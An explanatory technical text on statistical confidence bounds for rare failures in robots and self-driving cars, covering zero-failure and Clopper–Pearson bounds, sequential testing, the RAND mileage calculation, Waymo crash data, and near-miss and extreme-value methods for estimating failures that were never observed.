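Both kinds of guarantee also average over situations. Vovk gives the example of a method whose error rate is 5% overall but 10% for men and 0% for women. The delivery robot's bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to its usual mix of trips, but trips in the rain may be much more dangerous. If the analyst decides beforehand to treat rain separately, and the record contains 1,000 rainy trips without a collision, the bound for rainy trips is 3 in 1,000.

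The analyst cannot divide the record this way indefinitely. Vovk proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no useful guarantee of this kind can hold at every exact value of a continuous quantity such as temperature. No two trips share exactly the same temperature, so each value would have data from at most one trip.

An overall failure rate limits how common dangerous situations can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits from Markov's inequality, a basic result about averages. If the robot's overall collision probability is 3 in 10,000, at most 3% of its trips can have a collision probability of 1% or more. If more trips did, they alone would raise the overall probability above 3 in 10,000.

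### Records that contain failures

If k trips ended in failure, they have the k highest scores. The score at rank k + 1 is then the highest one below the threshold, so every possible failure scores above it. The share of possible trips that score above it follows Beta(k + 1, n − k), and the 95% quantile of this distribution is the 95% upper bound on p. For k = 0, this is the zero-failure bound. With one failure, an analyst needs 93 trials for a bound of 0.05, the same number as for the second-largest score in the table.

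Clopper and Pearson published this bound in 1934 without using sorted scores. They took the highest failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures is still at least δ. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies their formula to control programs that learned by trial and error. It runs a program repeatedly with noise added, counts the failures, and certifies the program only if the upper bound is no higher than the acceptable failure probability. At 90% confidence and an acceptable probability of 5%, a program that never fails needs 45 runs to be certified.

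The derivation from sorted scores has a gap here. The beta distribution applies to a rank fixed in advance, as with a tolerance limit, where the analyst chooses the rank and the data determine the score. Here the analyst has instead fixed the score as the failure threshold, so the rank depends on k, which is random.

Vincent and colleagues close the gap with a proof that starts from the true failure probability and identifies which values of k would produce a bound that is too low. For example, in Pál and Makai's figures for 100 runs, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 2.96% with no failures, 4.66% with one and 6.17% with two. If the true failure probability is 5%, the bound is too low only when the runs contain at most one failure. This has a 3.7% chance of happening, which is within the permitted 5%.

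The same reasoning works for any true probability p. More failures always give a higher bound, so the misleading counts are all those below some cutoff. The cutoff depends on p, which is unknown, but the rule for computing the bound ensures that these counts have a total probability of less than δ.

In the example, the error rate is 3.7% instead of the full 5% because failures come in whole numbers. Vincent and colleagues note that no rule can improve on this bound without adding randomness. A randomized rule could reach exactly 5%, but two analysts with the same record would then report different bounds, which would be hard to explain to a regulator.

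### Tied and rounded scores

Real scores are rarely continuous. A distance sensor may round to the nearest centimeter, and many trips where the system meets nobody may receive the same score. Chen and Zhou proved that ties can only raise the true confidence, so the calculated confidence is still safe to use.

Suppose a crude sensor gives 90% of trips a low score and 10% a high score. After 59 observed trips, the share of all trips that score above the largest observed score exceeds 5% only if all 59 scored low. The chance of that is 0.9^59, or 0.2%, so the confidence is 99.8%, compared with 95.2% for continuous scores. In general, the confidence equals the calculated level only if F reaches 1 − ε or comes arbitrarily close to it from below. Here, F jumps from 0.9 to 1 and skips 0.95.

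The limit applies only to trips that score strictly higher than the chosen value, which matters if a failure can tie with a near miss. For example, a sensor that rounds to the nearest 10 centimeters records both a contact and a 4-centimeter gap as zero, so both trips get the same score of 100. The analyst then has to count both as failures or find another way to tell them apart.

In the extreme case, every score is either 0 or 1, where 1 means failure. Vincent and colleagues point out that applying the order-statistic method to these scores gives the Clopper–Pearson bound again.

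### Tests on simulated robots

Vincent and colleagues use cost as the severity score for robot control programs and look for a limit that at least a share τ of runs will stay below. They rank the n observed costs from smallest to largest and set the limit at the cost with rank s. This is the lowest rank for which a binomial count of n trials, each with probability τ, is at most s − 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 runs, τ = 0.95 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the limit is the 99th-smallest cost, which is the second largest.

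To check the bounds, the team simulated three robots, Half Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer. The programs and physics were fixed, while the starting positions varied at random. For each robot, the team used 10,000 runs to establish the true value of the quantity being bounded. They then computed a bound from 100 fresh runs and repeated this 1,000 times. With 80% confidence and τ = 0.7, each bound was the 75th-smallest of the 100 costs. At least 80% of the bounds held, as the theory requires, and the rest fell below the true value.

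To test the bound on failure probability, the team counted a run as a failure if the Ant's torso left its normal range of heights. The usual variation in starting positions never caused a failure, so they tripled that variation. The experiment therefore confirms the method for fairly common failures in a simulator where runs are independent by design. The same mathematics applies to rare failures, but independence is much harder to ensure on a sidewalk.

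The team also tested using a bound to decide whether to accept a program. They wanted to accept a program only if its failure probability was at most 30%, and to wrongly accept a worse one at most 20% of the time. With 10 runs, this means accepting a program that fails at most once. A program with a failure probability of exactly 30% then passes about 15% of the time. One with a failure probability of 10% passes only about 74% of the time, so a test this small also rejects many good programs. The team tried 20 randomly generated programs, testing each one 1,000 times, and the acceptance rates closely matched the theory.

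Choosing the best of several programs requires a correction, for the same reason as choosing the best of several severity scores. In another experiment, a simulated hand had to turn over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. The team ran 20 candidate plans 30 times each and selected the plan with the lowest bound. Over 500 repetitions, the selected plan's bound held less often than the stated 80%. It held often enough after the team replaced each plan's error rate δ with 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m), where m is the number of plans. If the delivery company picked among 20 software versions, each with its own 10,000 clean trips, this correction would raise the 95% bound from 3 to 6 in 10,000.

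Vincent and colleagues also compare the order-statistic bound with others in the robotics literature and find it tighter. Some of the other bounds use a general inequality that limits the error in the whole distribution at once, which adds √(−ln(δ)/(2n)) to the observed failure rate. For 10,000 trips without a failure, this margin is 122 in 10,000, about 40 times the zero-failure bound. The inequality is adequate for estimating how often a robot finishes late, but much too loose for bounding the rate of rare collisions.

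### Why near misses do not lower the bound

Vincent and colleagues describe two ways to check whether enough runs stay below a fixed failure threshold. One can find the order statistic their rule selects and see whether it lies below the threshold, or count the failures and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound. The two checks always give the same answer, because the selected order statistic lies below the threshold exactly when the number of failures is small enough.

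For a fixed failure threshold, the scores don't improve the bound beyond what the failure count gives unless the analyst assumes more about their distribution. Suppose one robot's largest score in 10,000 trips was 40, meaning it never came within 60 centimeters of anyone, and another robot's was 99. Neither had a collision, so both get the same bound of 3 in 10,000.

The first robot's low scores don lower the bound, because the bound has to hold for every distribution, and the robot might have a brake that fails completely on 2 trips in 10,000 and works perfectly on all the others. Its scores would then never rise above 40 until it hit someone. It would have a 14% chance of completing 10,000 trips without a collision, the same as a robot with an equal collision probability and many near misses.

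The scores do help when the threshold isn't fixed in advance. From 10,000 trips, the company can say with at least 95% confidence that no more than 1 trip in 1,000 scores above the fifth-largest score in the record. That score corresponds to a distance that, with the same confidence, the robot keeps from people on at least 999 trips in 1,000. To say anything more about collisions, the company would need an assumption about how scores behave between the largest one observed and 100, for example that their frequency falls smoothly, with no jump straight to contact.

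## Computing the bound from counts and times

If failures are rare and independent, an analyst can compute the upper bound on their rate by looking up a factor for the number of failures and dividing it by the exposure (the trips, miles or hours in the record). The 3 in 3/n is the factor for zero failures. The factor increases with the number of failures and also depends on why the testing stopped.

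### Factors for observed events

When a robot makes many trips, each with the same small chance of an event, the number of events nearly follows a Poisson distribution. This distribution depends only on the expected number of events, m. The chance of seeing k or fewer is

P(k or fewer) = Σ e^(−m) m^j / j!, for j from 0 to k.

The 95% factor is the value of m at which this chance is 5%. The table lists the factor for several counts and the resulting bound for 10,000 trips.

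| Events | 95% factor | Bound per trip | Bound divided by observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00030 | – |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.00047 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.00063 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.00078 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 19.44 | 0.0019 | 1.6 |

For the delivery robot without its supervisors, counting the 3 prevented collisions gives a bound of 0.00078, or about 1 collision in 1,300 trips. Counting all 12 interventions gives 0.0019, or about 1 in 510. The lower figure is valid only if the reviewers were right that the other 9 interventions did not prevent collisions.

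The factors give slightly higher bounds than the exact Clopper–Pearson formula. For 3 failures in 100 runs, the exact bound is 7.57%, while the factor gives 7.75%. For 10,000 trips and the counts in the table, the two methods differ by less than 0.1%.

A single collision raises the bound by 58%. A company that wants a bound of 3 in 10,000 and expects one collision should plan about 15,800 trips. It has to set that number beforehand, because extending a program after a bad result changes the error rate, as explained below.

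### Using the times of failures

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that the robot runs for more than u hours without a failure is then e^(−λu), and the waits between successive failures are independent. If U is one of these waits, 2λU exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2). So 2λU has a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which statistical tables and spreadsheets include.

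When independent chi-square variables are added, their degrees of freedom add up too. If T is the total operating time at the k-th failure, it is the sum of k waits, so 2λT has a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. T is also an order statistic, the k-th smallest of the failure times. The 95% upper bound on the rate is

λ ≤ χ²(2k) / 2T,

where χ²(2k) is the value that a chi-square variable with 2k degrees of freedom stays below 95% of the time. For k = 3 that value is 12.59, so the bound is 6.30/T.

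Trips can replace hours when failures are rare. If the delivery company had decided in advance to stop at the third prevented collision, and this had happened on trip 10,000, the bound would be 6.30 in 10,000 trips. The company instead planned 10,000 trips and counted 3 prevented collisions, so its bound is 7.75 in 10,000 trips.

The difference comes from the fourth event. In the fixed program, it would have come after trip 10,000. The factor for stopping at a fourth event is 7.75. Dividing it by 10,000 instead of the later, unknown trip number makes the bound slightly too high, which is safe. The fixed-exposure formula therefore uses 2k + 2 degrees of freedom instead of 2k.

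Fairbanks (1978), in *Two Sided Confidence Intervals for an Exponential Parameter*, credits the statistician Garwood with the fixed-exposure bound, and Benjamin Epstein and Milton Sobel with much of the theory of stopping a test after a chosen number of failures. In *Life Testing* (1953), Epstein and Sobel considered experiments that record how long items last, or how long animals take to respond to a drug or to radiation. Waiting for every item to fail can take a very long time. They showed that, for certain distributions, stopping after the first r failures among n items gives estimates just as accurate as testing r items until all of them fail.

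With a constant failure rate, the third failure among 100 robots comes on average about 60 times sooner than the third failure among 3. Suppose 100 robots start together, failures occur at 40, 90 and 150 hours, and the company withdraws each robot that fails. The three failed robots ran for 280 hours and the other 97 ran for 150 hours each, for a total of 14,830 hours. Dividing 6.30 by this total gives a bound of 4.2 failures per 10,000 hours. But no robot has run for more than 150 hours, so if parts wear out with age, the bound doesn't apply to older robots.

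Many tests have both a limit on failures and a limit on time. Fairbanks gives Epstein's rule for these tests. The analyst uses 2k degrees of freedom if the test reached the failure limit first and 2k + 2 if time ran out first. The confidence is still at least 95%.

Analysts often report a two-sided interval, which has lower and upper limits and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Its upper limit is a 97.5% bound, with a factor of 3.69 for no failures and 8.77 for three. Epstein suggested allowing the full 5% on the upper side when there were no failures but could not prove that this was valid, and Fairbanks showed that it isn't. For example, if the true rate makes the expected number of failures 3, an analyst who switches in this way is wrong about 6% of the time. Analysts therefore have to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before counting the failures.

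### Stopping when the results look good

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, advise roboticists to write down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing. They warn against running trials until enough have succeeded. A tester who does this stops when chance has favored the results, and the standard bound does not account for that choice.

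An extreme case is a tester who needs 299 clean trips to show that a robot's failure probability is below 0.01, and starts again from zero after every failure. Any robot that can succeed will eventually complete 299 clean trips in a row. If its failure probability is p, the average number of trips this takes is

((1 − p)^(−299) − 1) / p.

For p = 0.01, the tester needs about 1,900 trips on average to get a clean record. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the tester fails about 19 times on average before reporting one. An analyst who counted all 19 failures in 1,900 trips would get a correct bound of about 0.015. The average number of trips rises to about 21,000 for p = 0.02 and to more than 90 million for p = 0.05.

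A tester who counts every failure can still go wrong by checking too often. At 95% confidence, a bound of 0.01 requires 299 trips with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. Each test is valid if the tester chooses it beforehand. But a tester who starts with the first test and continues to the second and then the third if the robot keeps failing will pass a robot with p = 0.01 about 9% of the time, not 5%. If the tester can keep extending the program indefinitely, that robot is certain to pass eventually.

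### Bounds that allow continuous checking

Some methods let the tester look at the results after every trip and stop at any time. These methods work like a betting game against the hypothesis that the robot fails on at least 1 trip in 100. The tester starts with $1 and bets part of the money on each trip being clean. In one version, a clean trip multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, and a failure cuts it to a tenth.

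If p is exactly 0.01, the tester breaks even on average, since 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If p is higher, the tester loses on average. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. A tester who does reach $20 can therefore stop and report with 95% confidence that p is below 0.01.

With no failures, this takes 332 trips instead of 299, and with one failure, it takes 587 instead of 473. The extra trips let the tester run the program without fixing its length in advance. The game also shows what is wrong with restarting after a failure, because a tester who restarts plays with a new dollar each time without counting the ones already lost.

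Playing the game against every possible value of p at once gives a confidence sequence. This is a series of bounds, one after each trip, that are all correct with at least 95% joint confidence. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues recommend confidence sequences for anyone who wants to keep testing until the results are good enough.

Other roboticists have recently used the betting method to compare control programs on real robots, where every trial takes up staff time. Their score tends to grow if the new program is better than the old one, and they stop testing once the score is high enough. The method can also give partial credit, for instance to a robot that picks up a cup but fails to put it on the shelf.

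### Starting again after a repair

A company that repairs the robot after each failure has a better reason to restart the count, because the earlier trips were made by a different system. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes tying each piece of test evidence to one configuration of an AI system and discarding evidence in proportion to how much a later change affects it. Under this proposal, the company would discard most of the delivery robot's failure-free trips after replacing its braking program, but almost none after repainting it.

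But if none of the repairs makes any difference, the company is in the same position as the tester who restarts after every failure, and it will eventually get a clean run.

One solution is to divide the permitted 5% error among the attempts. The first version gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. To show that p is below 0.01, the first version then needs 368 clean trips, the second 437 and the third 505. Each further attempt adds about 69 trips, a modest increase that allows testing to restart as often as necessary and removes the reward for making cosmetic repairs.

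### Reporting the best of several

A company that tests several versions side by side and reports the best one also needs to correct for that choice, as in the earlier experiment with the simulated hand. The formula used there assumes that the versions' results are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of versions, is valid even if the results are related, as they would be if all the versions drove the same streets on the same days.

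With five versions, each gets 1%, so the zero-failure factor rises from 3.00 to 4.61 and the bound for a version with 2,000 clean trips rises from 0.0015 to 0.0023. As with severity scores, the company can avoid the correction by using the first trips only to choose a version and computing the bound from new trips.

Testing whether one version is safer than another requires a different calculation. Suppose version A had 3 failures and version B had 12, each in 10,000 trips. If the two were equally safe, each of the 15 failures would be as likely to belong to A as to B, like 15 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of A having 3 or fewer would be 1.8%, so the evidence that A is safer is fairly strong.

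That result doesn't show whether A is safe enough. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues make this point about the odds ratio, a common measure for comparing two success rates. They note that two good programs can have the same odds ratio as two bad ones, and they recommend also reporting a bound for each program.

### The RAND calculation

The best-known use of these formulas is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.00 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

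This is the minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the factor is 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. That requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries, and would need other methods.

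The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant while the cars accumulate miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that developers update their cars throughout testing. They add that a death would probably lead to a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. A constant rate might still be a fair approximation if a simple, unchanging safety system, such as one that stops the car, prevents most serious failures.

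They also calculate how far prior evidence could reduce the mileage. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favorable case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human death rate. Driving without a death then only has to reduce that 10% to 5%, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. The saving is therefore justified only if the assessor had good grounds for being 90% confident.

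Redundancy is another possible shortcut. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, start from the 2019 death rate on German roads, about one per 250 million kilometers. If automated cars must be 10 times safer, and perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk, a direct test needs about 15 billion kilometers without a fatal perception error.

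Suppose a car has two perception systems, and it misses a pedestrian only if both fail at once. If their failures are independent, each system can fail as often as once in 70,000 kilometers. Showing this for both systems, with a Bonferroni correction for the two tests, takes about 260,000 kilometers per system.

The weak point is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks to classify simple images, and even the most different networks made errors with a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, if two networks have the same low error rate, then when one fails, the other also fails about 60% of the time, so the second network removes only about 40% of the failures. The datasets were small academic ones. Real cars combine different kinds of sensors, and doing so in the experiments reduced the correlation but did not remove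 it.

### Driverless miles through June 2026

Robotaxis have now driven almost as far as the RAND minimum. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel through June 2026, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. There are therefore no takeovers to interpret, although the cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations.

The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94.82%. These figures imply 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With the factor of 7.75 for three crashes, the 95% upper bound is 0.029 such crashes per million miles, or one per 35 million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, about seven times the bound, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

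The evidence is much weaker for deaths alone. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has too few miles to find a significant difference. Even if none of the 3 crashes killed anyone, the bound would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human death rate that RAND used.

Results for individual cities also need care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. The zero-failure bound there is 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

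In Austin, the bound after 21 million miles without a serious crash is 0.14, just below the benchmark of 0.17. With a correction for examining five cities, it rises to 0.22 and no longer shows an improvement. In Los Angeles, where the cars drove 67 million miles without a serious crash, the corrected bound of 0.07 is still less than half the benchmark of 0.15.

The bound leaves out other uncertainties in the comparison with human drivers. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with average driving rather than careful, sober driving. It covers only surface streets, and analysts caution that the cars stick to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also combines miles from many software versions, so the bound describes the fleet's history and may not apply to the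 current version.

Missing reports could affect both the Waymo and human crash counts. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot obtain the report in time. One more serious crash would raise the bound from 0.029 to 0.034. The human benchmark for serious injuries does not correct for crashes that nobody reported to the police, so it probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

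The size of the advantage also depends on which crashes are counted. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, compared with Waymo's own figures of 82% for crashes with any injury and 95% for serious ones.

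Comparisons with human drivers depend on whether the rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right one for comparison. Using the first would overstate the robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.8, and collecting more miles of data would not reduce the error.

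## Using near misses to bound failures never seen

Near misses can lower the bound on a robot's collision rate only if the analyst adds an assumption about how near misses relate to collisions. Without that assumption, the bound must also hold for robots like the earlier one whose brake fails completely on 2 trips in 10,000 and works perfectly on the others. That robot never scores above 40 until it hits someone, so its record gives no warning. The methods below lower the bound by ruling out such robots.

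### Multiplying two bounds

The simplest method splits the collision rate into two factors. If every collision begins as a near miss, then

P(collision) = P(near miss) × P(near miss becomes a collision).

In the example record, the delivery robot had 20 near misses in 10,000 trips, and reviewers judged that 3 of them would have become collisions if nobody had intervened. To bound the robot's collision rate without its supervisors at 95% confidence overall, the analyst can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the bound on each factor. The bounds are then 0.0031 for the near-miss rate and 0.379 for the chance that a near miss becomes a collision. Their product is 0.0012, a looser bound than the 0.00078 that comes from counting the 3 prevented collisions directly.

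The method adds nothing here because the number of near misses cancels out. Multiplying 20/10,000 by 3/20 gives 3/10,000, which leaves the estimate unchanged, but the analyst now has to allow for uncertainty in two ratios instead of one.

Estimating the second factor from other data can help. Suppose the company has recordings of 500 near misses involving the same software in other cities. It replays them in simulation without a supervisor, and 50 end in a collision. The 97.5% bound on the second factor falls to 0.130, and the product falls to 4.0 in 10,000, about half the direct bound. This assumes that near misses in those cities are as likely to become collisions as those at the company's own sites, and that the simulation accurately reproduces what would have happened.

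The product also leaves out collisions with no near miss before them, such as those caused by a sudden brake failure. The company could add a separate bound for these. The record contains no such collisions in 10,000 trips, and with the permitted error now divided among three bounds, this bound alone is 4.1 in 10,000. The total is 8.3 in 10,000, slightly worse than the direct bound. So the gain depends on some other reason to believe sudden collisions are very rare.

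Near-miss data can also leave out whole types of collision. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) reports that most near-miss models of road traffic cover only encounters between vehicles. These models omit close calls with curbs and barriers, although collisions with them account for a large share of severe crashes in which a vehicle leaves the road.

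### Assuming that the tail falls fast enough

With a severity score, we can make a different kind of assumption about how quickly high scores become rarer. Del Castillo and Puig (2025) use such an assumption in *Evaluating Probabilities Without Model Risk* to extend the zero-failure bound past the largest recorded score.

Let S(x) be the share of all possible trips that score x or more, and let x_max be the largest of n recorded scores. As derived earlier, S(x_max) exceeds a/n with probability (1 − a/n)^n, or about e^(−a). With a = 3, this probability is 5%, so S(x_max) is at most 3/n with 95% confidence.

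Now assume that x × S(x) never increases beyond x_max. If failure begins at a score of ν, then

ν × S(ν) ≤ x_max × S(x_max) ≤ a × x_max / n,

and dividing by ν gives

S(ν) ≤ a × x_max / (nν).

Suppose the company divides its scores by 100, so that contact has a score of 1.0, and the largest score in 1,000 trips is 0.6. The bound is 3 × 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.0018, compared with 0.003 from the zero-failure rule.

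In this example, the assumption means that at least 40% of the trips that score above 0.6 end without contact. That is plausible if the robot usually sees people and brakes for them, and only sometimes brakes too late. It is false for the robot with the failing brake, whose trips score either below 0.4 or exactly 1.0.

According to the paper's abstract, the method requires only a finite average, but this is not enough. Any score with a ceiling has a finite average, including that of the robot with the failing brake. As calculated earlier, that robot has a 14% chance of a clean record over 10,000 trips. With a clean record, its largest score would be at most 0.4, giving a bound of at most 1.2 in 10,000. The bound would be too low in 14% of such programs, not the promised 5%. The paper's proof does include the stronger condition on x × S(x).

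The bound also depends on the gap at which the score reaches zero. If that gap is 1 meter, a gap of 40 centimeters scores 0.6, and the same 1,000 trips give a bound of 0.0018. If it is 2 meters, the score is 0.8 and the bound is 0.0024. If it is half a meter, the score is 0.2 and the bound is 0.0006. The lowest bound requires the strongest assumption, that at least 80% of trips with gaps under 40 centimeters avoid contact. An analyst therefore has to fix the scale in advance and defend the assumption it requires.

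Using near misses lowers the bound only slightly if the robot has already come very close to someone. If the closest near miss in the example record was at 5 centimeters, the largest score is 0.95, and the bound falls from 3.0 to 2.85 failures per 10,000 trips.

Del Castillo and Puig prefer a = 1, because a = 3 usually gives a bound about three times too high. In their simulations, the a = 1 bound held about 63% of the time at the level that one value in n exceeds, and more often at higher levels. For one slowly falling distribution, it held 87% of the time at the level that one value in 2n exceeds, and 99% at one in 5n. These higher percentages depend on the distribution, so a company that has promised 95% confidence still needs a = 3.

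Del Castillo and Puig also show that a poor choice of tail can badly underestimate the probability of extreme events. They fitted a bell curve to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones stock index from 2015 to 2022. The curve gave a one-day fall of more than 10% a probability of about 1 in 70 quadrillion, but two such falls happened in March 2020.

### Finding the worst tail of a given shape

An analyst can also assume only the general shape of the tail and find the distribution with that shape that makes failure most likely. *On Optimization over Tail Distributions* (Mottet and Lam, 2017) starts with a tail whose density, the height of a smoothed histogram, never increases past a cutoff u. This assumption rules out a gap in the scores followed by a cluster of collisions.

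Suppose a share β of trips score above u, and no trip can score above M. The worst case spreads β evenly from u to M, so the share of failures is at most

β × (M − ν) / (M − u).

This is useful only if the score continues past the moment of contact. A simulated replay could provide such a score by extending the robot's path through the pedestrian's position and measuring the overlap. If the overlap never exceeds 20 centimeters, M is 1.2. With the largest recorded score, 0.6, as the cutoff, β is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. A third of the range from 0.6 to 1.2 lies at or above 1.0, so the bound is a third of 0.003, or 0.001.

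Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, make the stronger assumption that the density is convex, so it falls steeply at first and then more gently. They point out that all the common textbook distributions have convex tails. With the same β and M, the worst-case density is a straight line that falls to zero at M, which gives a bound of one-ninth of β.

The table shows what each assumption does to the bound for the same 1,000 trips, with a largest score of 0.6.

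| Assumption beyond the largest score | 95% bound on failures |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0030 |
| x × S(x) never increases | 0.0018 |
| Density never rises, no score above 1.2 | 0.0010 |
| Density is convex, no score above 1.2 | 0.0003 |

The same data give bounds that differ by a factor of nine. Without the limit of 1.2, the last two bounds would return to 0.0030, because the worst tail could then be extremely thin and long, with almost all of β beyond the point of failure.

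If there is no such limit, Lam and Mottet can still use the height and slope of the density at the cutoff. A convex density never drops below its tangent, so the probability close to the cutoff is at least the area of the triangle under the tangent. If the density at the cutoff has height h and is falling at rate s, that area is h²/(2s). When the triangle ends before the failure threshold, the probability of failure is at most β − h²/(2s).

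This bound can be very cautious. Suppose 1% of trips score above 0.5, and beyond that point the tail is exponential, shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 with every 0.1. The true failure rate is 0.7 in 10,000. At the cutoff, h is 0.1 and s is 1, so the triangle contains half of the 1%. The bound is the other half, 50 in 10,000, whereas the direct bound from 1,000 clean trips is only 30 in 10,000. Lam and Mottet acknowledge that their bounds can be too pessimistic and recommend them mainly for small samples.

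Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, prove that the worst-case bound holds with 95% confidence if the shape assumption is true and the inputs estimated from data are all correct with 95% confidence. They also tighten the bound by adding information, such as limits on the average score above the cutoff.

### Fitting a tail with extreme value theory

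Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in samples, goes further and provides a formula for the tail. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Among the trips that score above u, the share that score above x is about

(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how far scores typically go past the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential tail. The tail is heavier than that if ξ is positive, and if ξ is negative it ends at u − σ/ξ, above which scores have zero probability under the model.

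To use it, the analyst chooses u, collects the scores above it and thins out any that come from the same incident. The analyst then finds the σ and ξ that make the remaining scores most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The estimated failure probability is the share of all trips that score above u, multiplied by the formula's value at the failure threshold.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 trips score above 0.5, and σ is 0.1. The estimate then depends heavily on ξ:

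| Shape ξ | Estimated collisions per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 |

With 100 scores above the threshold, ξ is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. If the best estimate is zero, the data are therefore compatible with every row of the table, from no collisions at all to slightly more than the zero-failure bound of 3.0. (The table keeps σ fixed for simplicity, whereas a full analysis varies both.)

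A common way to calculate the confidence bound is to test many candidate failure probabilities. For each candidate, the analyst finds the best-fitting tail that would produce it, and keeps the candidate if that tail's log-likelihood is within 1.35 of the best overall. The highest candidate kept is the approximate 95% upper bound. This usually works better than adding a margin of error to the estimate, because the uncertainty is very lopsided.

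Another version of the theory divides the data into blocks and models the largest value in each. The delivery company could use site-days as blocks so that several close calls on one icy afternoon wouldn't count as separate evidence, but it would then have only 100 values to fit.

### Choosing the threshold

If u is too low, the scores above it include some from ordinary trips, which the formula does not describe, and this biases the estimate. If u is too high, too few scores remain to estimate ξ. Bai and colleagues note that a small sample may have no threshold that avoids both problems.

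Analysts usually choose u from plots. One plot shows the average amount by which scores exceed each possible threshold, and it should become a straight line once the formula applies. Others show whether the fitted shape and a rescaled version of σ stay steady as u rises. Whether a plot looks straight or steady is subjective, and the rules of thumb for choosing u differ. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that used the top 5%, 10% or 12% of values.

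Yue and colleagues studied rear-end near misses at three intersections in Surrey, Canada. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next arriving there, with zero counting as a crash. At one intersection, they used plots to choose a threshold of 0.9 seconds, below which a gap counted as extreme. Their own method, which estimates the threshold together with the rest of the model, put it at about 1.5 seconds.

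### Why the interval is only approximate

The zero-failure bound has at least 95% confidence for any sample size, provided that its assumptions about the trials hold. An interval from extreme value theory does not have this guarantee. Its formula is an approximation that becomes exact as the threshold approaches the top of the range, but Lam and Mottet point out that the theorem behind it doesn't establish how high the threshold must be. The usual method for calculating the interval is also exact only in the limit of many scores above the threshold.

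The interval covers the uncertainty in σ and ξ, but not the possibility that the formula is wrong. If the tail changes shape between the highest recorded score and the failure threshold, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true rate. For the robot with the failing brake, a model fitted to scores below 0.4 would probably put the collision rate close to zero. Jones and colleagues make a similar assumption when they forecast rare responses from language models.

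### Comparing predictions with recorded crashes

Crash predictions based on near misses can be tested directly in road traffic, because intersections have enough crashes for comparison. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) does this for five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England. It compares predictions from simulated near misses with police records, which show about 17 crashes between vehicles at the five sites from 2021 to 2023.

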